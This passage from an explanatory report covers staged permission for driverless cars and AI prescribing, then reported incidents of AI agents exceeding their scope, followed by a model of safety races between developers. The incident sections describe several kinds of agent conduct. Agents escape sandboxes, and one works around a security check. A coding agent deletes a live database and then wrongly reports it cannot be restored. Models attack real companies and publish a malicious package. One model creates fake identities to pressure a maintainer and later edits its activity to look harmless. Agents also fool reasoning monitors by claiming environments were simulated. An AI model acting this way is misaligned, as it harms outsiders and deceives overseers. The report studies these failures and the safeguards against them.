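Anthropic's experiment with planted commands comes closest to the first of these measurements, and its results favour habit as the explanation. But it compared people at different points in a session rather than people with different amounts of experience, and none of them was working on their own project. Most of the other measurements would require months of records on the same users and agents, which only the companies have.

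A single operator can still learn a lot from a small test. The clothes shop could add one improper refund a week to the requests its staff review, set up so that no money moves, and count how many they catch. If staff catch nearly all of them, the shop has some evidence that its approvals work. If staff miss most of them, the shop should rely on approvals less, and should not raise the cap because of how many refunds staff have approved without complaint.

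## Staged permission in driving and medicine

The clothes shop decides for itself how much freedom to give its refund agent. Driverless cars and AI systems that prescribe medicine also do one job with little supervision, but a public authority sets their limits. The authority can widen those limits in stages as evidence comes in, and tighten them when something goes wrong.

### Where a driverless car may drive

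An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself, including the area, type of road, speed, hours and weather. It is the car's equivalent of an agent's scope. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, in its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* rules, requires a manufacturer to name this domain when it applies for a permit. The manufacturer must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves in areas outside the domain. It must also list conditions the cars can't handle reliably, which might include snow, fog or construction zones. For each one, it must explain what a car does, which might be to pull out of traffic and stop.

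The manufacturer of an ordinary car must complete at least 50,000 test miles throughout the intended domain before it applies for approval. It needs new approval to add an area or a type of road, change the hours, drop a restriction, use another vehicle, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Each application for a change requires at least 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the cars are safe.

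Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has widened its domain in California several times. The DMV decides where its cars can drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they can carry paying passengers without a driver. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates.

| DMV approval | Area | Approval for passenger service |
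|---|---|---|
| By December 2022 | San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County | August 2023 |
| January 2024 | Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | March 2024 |
| March 2025 | More of the Peninsula, and San José | May 2025 |
| November 2025 | More of Northern and Southern California, with a new vehicle | August 2026 |

Waymo first took members of the public onto freeways in November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). Passengers could then ride 45 miles down U.S. Route 101 from central San Francisco to San José's airport, according to Police1.

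Few companies get permission to deploy driverless cars. An analysis for the California State Assembly counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver on board, six that had received a permit to test without a driver, and three that had received a permit to deploy cars without a driver. One company, Cruise, has lost its permits for both driverless testing and deployment.

### Waymo's record on city streets

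By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which is 82% fewer. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% less frequent. The reduction in injury crashes ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

This is Waymo's own analysis, but it uses federally required crash reports, and the company publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which favours its cars. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would still be about three quarters lower than the human rate. The human figure includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison does not show how the cars would do against careful,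 sober ones.

The figures are strong evidence that Waymo's service has been much safer than human driving on city streets. They don't cover freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison. They also combine every version of the software that has driven without a human driver. There are still too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

### The freeway ban

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo car appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

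Waymo's cars had also driven into freeway construction zones on May 18. A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* said that restrictions and corrective measures had followed the May incidents, and that the new incidents came after them. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the incident on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in other states, where California's order did not apply.

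The DMV acted within six days and withdrew only the permission involved in the trouble, so the cars kept running on city streets. Its rules also let it reduce the number of cars, shorten their hours or require a person on board. Since July 2026 manufacturers have also had to certify that they will direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of an emergency official's message. To get a permission back, a manufacturer submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem. The weak point is judging whether a problem is solved, since the measures taken after May didn't prevent the incidents in November.

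No one could have foreseen this from injury statistics. If a car drives through a work zone and misses a road worker by a few feet, the count of injury crashes doesn't change. An authority that wants to act before someone gets hurt also has to collect reports of such near misses.

The incidents also show that some limits on a car are much easier to enforce than others. Software can keep the car inside an approved area by comparing its position with a map. But a construction closure may appear overnight, so the car has to recognise the cones and signs itself. Like a written instruction to a refund agent, this kind of limit depends on the judgement of the system it is supposed to restrain.

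### Prescriptions in stages

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and after that checks a weekly sample.

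The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) suspends some state rules for 12 months, and only for the activities in Nolla's proposal. All parties, including the state's licensing division, must consent in writing to any change to the proposal. Nolla also can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm to patients, which gives the company a reason to keep checking the system's work.

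Another Utah pilot sets explicit pass marks. A company called Legion uses AI to renew certain psychiatric prescriptions, such as common antidepressants, but not to start new ones or change doses. A physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to a pharmacy, and the pilot advances only if physicians agree with the AI more than 98% of the time. Physicians then review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions are sent, and agreement must exceed 99% before the company moves to monthly samples. The Utah Department of Commerce says the AI must hand a case to a clinician if the patient asks or if it detects, for example, suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

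In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications. The board objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting it, and warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment if nobody reassessed them. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which the state sent a day later. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the incidents reported in the pilot posed at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients, but the board was partly worried about slow harm that a patient might not report.

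In a similar dispute in California, San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's latest expansion because stalled cars could block buses and trolleys, and argued that cities should have a say. The California Public Utilities Commission replied that its staff could not consider these points because the DMV is responsible for road safety and local control belongs in a separate process. In both states, a body with direct knowledge of the possible harm had no power to stop the expansion.

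### What a run without errors can show

Suppose that a physician finds no serious error in the first n cases. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of it is the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The table applies this rule to the two Utah pilots, on the assumption that no serious error occurs.

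| Stage completed | Total cases | Upper bound on the serious error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Acne, approval before each prescription | 100 | 3% |
| Acne, review afterwards | 500 | 0.6% |
| Psychiatric renewals, review before sending | 250 | 1.2% |
| Psychiatric renewals, review afterwards | 1,250 | 0.24% |

A bound of 3% is weak evidence of safety, but a physician has approved each of those first 100 prescriptions, so a mistake may be caught before it reaches the patient. The evidence is better after 500 cases, but it still allows for up to 60 serious errors in the next 10,000 patients. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a serious error does, since a rash from the wrong acne cream usually matters far less than a missed sign of mania.

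The pass marks for psychiatric renewals are less strict than they look. A system that disagrees with physicians in 3% of cases would still have about a one in eight chance of passing the first stage, which allows up to four disagreements in 250 cases. The longer second stage is meant to catch such a system.

The required test miles can establish little about a car's safety. By the same rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash gives an upper bound of 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. Lowering the bound to the human rate would take about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. The DMV therefore has to rely heavily on the safety case before it grants a permit and on reports from the road afterwards.

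The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the bound doubles, to 1.2% after 500 acne patients. The testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands missed far more than half. Physicians have more training and more at stake, but they can also get used to agreeing with the AI. A pilot could check for this by having physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

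It also assumes that the cases are independent. Cars from one company share much of their software, so a situation that confuses one will probably confuse the next, as happened with the three cars on Route 101. A prescribing system that makes a mistake with one patient will probably repeat it with others who have the same unusual condition. Five hundred similar cases therefore contain less information than 500 varied ones.

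### When the patients or the software change

An error rate applies only to a particular system and a particular group of patients. Suppose that an acne system makes a serious mistake with 0.1% of patients who have only acne but with 10% of those who also have another skin disease. If only 1% of the first 500 patients have the other disease, the system has about a 37% chance of completing all 500 without a serious error. If the company then advertises to dermatology clinics and the share with the other disease rises to 20%, the error rate becomes about 2%. That is more than three times the bound, which was calculated correctly but only for the earlier mix of patients.

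A new model causes the same problem. It handled none of the first 500 cases, so physicians can't judge it from them with certainty, and strictly the count starts again at zero. Physicians would find new errors only slowly through the weekly sample. If it contained 20 cases, they would need 25 weeks to check another 500. The company could speed this up by running the new model on the old cases and comparing its choices with the physicians' decisions, provided the model had not been trained on those cases.

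The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise planned changes to a device's software in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, the maker of software that detects a lung disease on scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner and commit in advance to a minimum accuracy. A change that lets the software diagnose a different disease would fall outside such a plan.

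California's rules for self-driving cars require approval for new areas, roads and hours, but not for a new version of the driving software. Waymo tests each new version against its own criteria before release, so the company normally decides whether an update is ready. The state can step in later if the cars prove dangerous. An authority that wanted to keep a system's scope fixed would need to control both where the system works and what software it runs.

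### Could software agents earn permission in the same way?

The refund agent could go through stages much like those in Utah. Staff would approve its first 100 refunds, review the next 400 after they were issued, and then check a weekly sample. Refunds are similar enough for the agent's record on early ones to help predict how it will handle later ones, and the shop could restart the stages whenever it changed the model. But repeated fraud is a much bigger problem for the agent than for a car or an acne system. A fraudster who finds a message that fools the agent will send it again, so the agent may receive more of the cases it handles badly. The shop would therefore need to keep its cap on refunds even after a long run without errors.

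General-purpose agents lack most of the conditions that make staged permission work.

Driving and prescribing for acne are stable tasks that stay roughly the same from month to month, so past cases are a guide to future ones. A general-purpose agent may write software on Monday and negotiate with a supplier on Tuesday. Five hundred good programs are little evidence of how well it negotiates, just as millions of miles on city streets were little evidence of how well a car would handle freeway construction zones. The system also has to stay the same long enough for evidence to be collected. Waymo waited nearly nine months between the DMV's approval of its latest expansion and the approval for passenger service, and a company that sells software agents may replace the model in that time.

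Other drivers can see and film a car in the wrong place, and manufacturers have to report crashes. But if an agent copies customer records to an outside service, the customers may never find out, and authorities can't withdraw permission over harm that nobody has noticed.

A car endangers the people near it, and a bad prescription usually harms one patient. But an agent with access to a company's mailing list can send the same false statement to 10,000 customers before anyone checks it. Checking a sample of the agent's work afterwards is much less useful when the first error can be this large.

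The DMV could stop Waymo's freeway driving because one known company operated the cars under one permit. A shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds needs no such permit, so a regulator has no comparable permission to restrict or withdraw. A company that hosts a model can cut off a customer's access, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

The missing permit is the easiest of these to supply, because a regulator can license a job without licensing the model that does it. Medical regulators could require staged review for any agent that prescribes, and financial regulators for any agent that approves loans, even if the same general-purpose model did both jobs. Each licence would cover a task whose cases can be counted and whose operator is responsible for it. Such licences would not help with an agent doing open-ended research, because its operator could not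 say in advance what counts as a case.

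## Incidents in which agents exceeded their scope

An agent that exceeds its scope may leave traces only in its operator's logs, so most of what the public knows about such cases comes from companies and institutes that searched their own records and published what they found. In some cases from 2025 and 2026, a barrier meant to confine the agent failed. In others, no barrier kept the agent out of systems it had no authority to access.

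### When a barrier failed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work unattended for very long periods. OpenAI tested it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. Under the contest's rules, entrants post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one found a way through after an hour and posted its entry on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it, including one from an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

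In another task, the same model tried to get other systems' private solutions. When a security check blocked it, the model worked around the check and told the user it had done so. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews an agent's whole course of action and can stop it. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and trained this one to do better. In replays of earlier incidents, the new safeguards missed only minor cases, such as an attempt to get into other employees' computing jobs for no good reason. OpenAI then restored limited access.

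A more serious case became public on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The software developer Willison (2026) explains that the models were trying to get the solutions to the cybersecurity test under way. OpenAI later put the number of compromised services at four, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*.

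In August OpenAI introduced stricter monitoring. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated tools are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run.

The next failure came on September 20, while an agent was training on search tasks with a stored copy of the web. OpenAI meant the agent to have no access to the live internet, but IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

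Reaching a chatbot is far less serious than breaking into a company, but it showed that OpenAI's safety case for the training was wrong to assume that the model could not reach the live internet. The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect this one, but nothing stopped the model for two and a half hours, so detection did little to limit it during that time.

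These cases support the earlier worry that a more capable model will find more flaws in a boundary. The coding contest is the clearest example, since OpenAI's earlier models stopped when they met the same kind of obstacle.

### When the agent had more access than authority

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but only that instruction protected the live database. The agent deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and more than 1,000 companies, and then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore it. Lemkin discovered the loss himself and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began separating development databases from live ones.

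After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which agents exceeded their scope. In August, while preparing material for METR, it found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had missed. All four occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve secret data.

| Model | What the agent did | What followed |
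|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort its task. | Anthropic found the case about seven months later. |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. | It downloaded user data and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real, but did not stop for that reason. |
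| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. | Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. The agent used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. |
| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. | It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. |

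The instructions in each exercise said that the agent had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up by Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open. The agents therefore didn't have to get past the barrier that Anthropic had intended. The instructions also didn't state which systems the agent was allowed to attack. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package automatically. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

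The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

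In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people. Although AISI had set up the runs as separate tests, one agent used the open internet to leave public offers of help for other agents working on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse. Later agents found and used them.

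The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. On July 28, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, but said that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in those cases had depended on people being vigilant.

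In one documented case outside testing, the maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision, according to Anthropic (2026). It could publish text without any check on the text's purpose.

### A narrow task leaves the means open

The cases of excess access are the most directly relevant to scope restriction because the agents were pursuing narrow, assigned goals. A capture-the-flag exercise has a defined result and an end. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model had any goal beyond the exercise, and AISI concluded that its agents acted to complete their assigned challenge. The agents harmed or tried to harm outsiders because that looked like a way to finish.

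Drexler's argument that bounded services have little use for extra power assumes that their resources and time are bounded as well as their results. Anthropic's agents worked for between 10 and 34 hours with access to the whole internet. Their assignment specified what to retrieve but did not limit where they could look for it. Yudkowsky's example of an order to paint every car pink has the same gap, since the order does not limit what the system may do to carry it out.

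Several of the agents also had no permitted way to succeed. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within its scope. In Anthropic's tests, some agents could not reach the fictional target. This resembles the laboratory finding that agents use excessive permissions more often when their ordinary tools fail. The lack of a permitted way to succeed is only part of the explanation, because other agents in AISI's test went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

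A better barrier can fix a flaw in a sandbox, but excess access is harder to fix in deployed agents because most of them need some access to outsiders to be useful. The clothes shop can test its refund agent offline, but in service the agent has to write to real customers. If its score depends on closing requests, it might write to a customer under an invented name and urge her to withdraw her claim. It would need only its permission to send messages. The shop could prevent this particular trick by having software fill in the sender's name, but only if someone anticipated it.

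### Biased reasoning and recklessness

In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, reasoning that the models had been told they were offline and so mistook real systems for simulated ones. In September it withdrew that assessment, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now saw two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to complete a task even when this could cause harm.

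The malicious package case is the best evidence of bias. Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then decided that the internet it had reached was simulated, partly because the date was in 2026. Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the run, and the copies were much more likely to interpret it as a sign of a real system. One explanation for the difference is a desire to finish the task. Another is that the original run began with a false statement that there was no internet access, which the copies were not shown.

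Anthropic also reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Stronger evidence that the situation was real had little effect on Mythos 5 until it was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had treated its target as real but the company as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original incident but continued its attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

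Anthropic's separate assessment of the AISI case, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs and calls its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had found no attempt to hide evidence or work with other agents in its own four incidents, but the AISI case included both.

### Replaying the attack

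AISI tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped with better information. When an agent works for a long time, software periodically replaces the record of its work with a shorter summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so its actions could not affect anyone.

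The added information did not lower the rate of attack. Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly, about four additions were enough for it to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. A model can therefore describe its limits correctly and still break them while working on a task. This is a reason to distrust the common practice of testing an agent's understanding by asking it what it may do.

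An explicit prohibition worked much better than stating the facts alone. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The clothes shop would do better to write "do not contact customers about anything except their refund" than to explain who the customers are and rely on the agent to infer the rule. It would still need a barrier, because the prohibition failed in about one run in eight.

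The replays probably overstate how readily the model would begin such an attack, because each replay started with the attack already under way. The researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

Five other models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never did. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depended on the question they were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

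Mythos 5's explanations were often plainly wrong. In 90% of its answers about the maintainer, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that he was simulated, although many human developers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the target was fake. Less capable Anthropic models used these arguments less than Mythos 5 did, so a simple lack of ability doesn't explain them.

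It is uncertain what in its training caused this. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for reasoning their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they call their evidence indirect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experimental model trained on 80 environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, misbehaving more than any publicly available model Anthropic tested. Cheating in training can therefore produce behaviour like that in the incidents. But Anthropic's later analysis found that biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, and it identified no single cause for Mythos 5's conduct.

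### Safeguards off and newer models

All the cybersecurity incidents at Anthropic and AISI involved models without the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, would have blocked its three main incidents. The automated review in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. Anthropic's new monitors, which can stop a test mid-run, also caught such behaviour reliably.

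A different kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the malicious package because it too was persuaded by the model's claim that everything was simulated. A safeguard that checks actions, like the check on refunds that ignores an agent's reasons, is harder to persuade. However, filters against cyberattacks would not detect a refund agent misleading a customer.

The assignments were also unlike most business tasks. Each agent had been told to break into something, so attacking the wrong target differed little from doing the task. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The attack on the matplotlib maintainer shows that an agent doing normal programming work can also attack an outsider, although it is only one case.

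Newer models have generally done better, but the evidence is hard to interpret. To see whether the attack was an isolated event, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not going ahead |
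|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, Opus 5.5 mostly because it treated an attack as forbidden and GPT-5.5 mostly because it reasoned that an attack would not work. GPT-5.5 might therefore behave worse where an attack was easier. GPT-6 Astra's score of 32% is also hard to assess, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

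Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, but they also became much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes the improvement to better training, while AISI suspects that awareness of the test may explain it. Anthropic has some support for its view, because it found that adding alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test the model had not trained on. AISI's doubt is also reasonable, since a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use.

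The result also depends on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulation of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That 30% is far above the 1% or less that these two newer models scored in AISI's challenges. Both took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the 30% may exaggerate what they would do to real targets. However, Mythos 5 also said its environment was simulated when it was acting on the real internet.

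### Training and testing offline

After the incidents, developers and testers began to remove the access that had made them possible. Anthropic now asks outside partners who test its unreleased models without the usual filters to run cybersecurity tests in a sandbox with no internet access by default. Before a test, partners should check the isolation, have the model look for weaknesses under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. The prompt should state which targets and actions are in scope, as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). Such instructions would have helped in Anthropic's own incidents, where the claim that the model had no internet access was false. A monitor should end any run that goes out of scope.

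UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI now requires a justification for internet access in each test and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run.

OpenAI went further in October, when it said it would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

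Moving tests offline protects outsiders only if the environment is actually offline. Anthropic's four incidents and OpenAI's September incident all happened in environments that their operators believed had no live internet access. Repeatedly checking test environments for internet access may therefore help more than adding another rule that prohibits it.

Developers also learn less from offline tests about how an agent will treat real people and live websites. A test with a simulated maintainer can show that an agent is willing to deceive someone, but a model that recognises the simulation may behave better or worse than it would with a real person. Developers will still have to connect most agents to the outside world when they release them. They could do this in stages, as OpenAI did when it restored limited access to its long-running model, with few users at first and a monitor that can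 pause the work.

### Why METR judged the risk to be low

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called its risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

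The review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but removed nothing. After seeing some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR is also investigating Anthropic's four incidents, with much wider access to records and staff.

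METR's judgement is about catastrophe, so it is compatible with agents exceeding their scope in many smaller ways. The reason behind it will also weaken as models improve. If developers want to rely on limits to agents' scope instead, those limits must be reliable before models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

### What the cases say about ordinary use

Case reports show that a type of failure can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8%. In Anthropic's first review, the three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second, but the comparison means little because AISI gave every agent internet access and a very hard challenge, while Anthropic searched a large and varied collection of runs in which a model might have got online.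 Neither set of runs resembles ordinary use, such as a normal week at the clothes shop.

These tests probably make such behaviour look more common than it is, since the agents were told to attack and ran without filters. Other factors make it look rarer. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed, Anthropic's first review missed a case, and companies that never search their records won't find incidents to report. Järviniemi and colleagues note that models from Google and Meta have also been involved in incidents, so the problem is not confined to the two companies with the most detailed reports.

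After finding its fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its testing, training and other internal work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence that such serious cases were rare in those transcripts, but it is little evidence about customers' agents or about smaller breaches, such as reading a file that the task did not require.

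At least one feature of the incidents, a model's belief that it is in a simulation, also occurs in real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models appeared to believe this in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. A model that mistakes real work for a simulation has one less reason to be careful, though the finding doesn't mean that these models did anything harmful.

The laboratory rates described earlier don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because researchers chose many of the test tasks to tempt the agent. To estimate that rate, a company would have to draw runs at random from customers' work and compare each agent's actions with what its user had authorised. Anthropic has already classified about a million actions by customers' agents to measure their autonomy, so such a study seems feasible. The hardest part would be finding out what each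 user had authorised, since many users never write it down.

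## Competition between developers

A clothes shop can buy its refund agent from several suppliers, and a supplier that keeps its agents narrow may lose the sale to one that doesn't. A laboratory that pauses training so it can repair a sandbox gives its rivals time to catch up. Theorists modelled this pressure long before 2026, when the largest companies had to decide in public whether to slow down.

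### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

c − s,

so each unit of safety costs a unit of speed, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins. At e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

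Suppose team A has a capability of 1.4, team B has 1.1, both know this, and e is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, B can win by going just below 0.5. B then has about a 50% chance of success, worth 0.5, while letting A win is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. So B would cut its safety, and A has to cut its own to stay ahead, until A reaches 0.6. At that point B could win only with a safety level below 0.3, and letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. B gains nothing by cutting further, so A wins with a 40% chance of disaster.

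The leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, the level of hostility, up to a maximum of 1. Under full hostility (e = 1), a leader with a lead of 0.3 would have a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70%.

The table applies the model's formulas to teams whose capabilities are random, with μ = 2.

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
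|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The chance of disaster rises with hostility and, in these cases, with the number of teams, because more teams usually means the second-place team is closer to the leader. It also rises as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts back on safety, while one that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to. The effects of team numbers and knowledge have exceptions. If capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, since a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win. When hostility and μ are both low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities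 than to know only its own.

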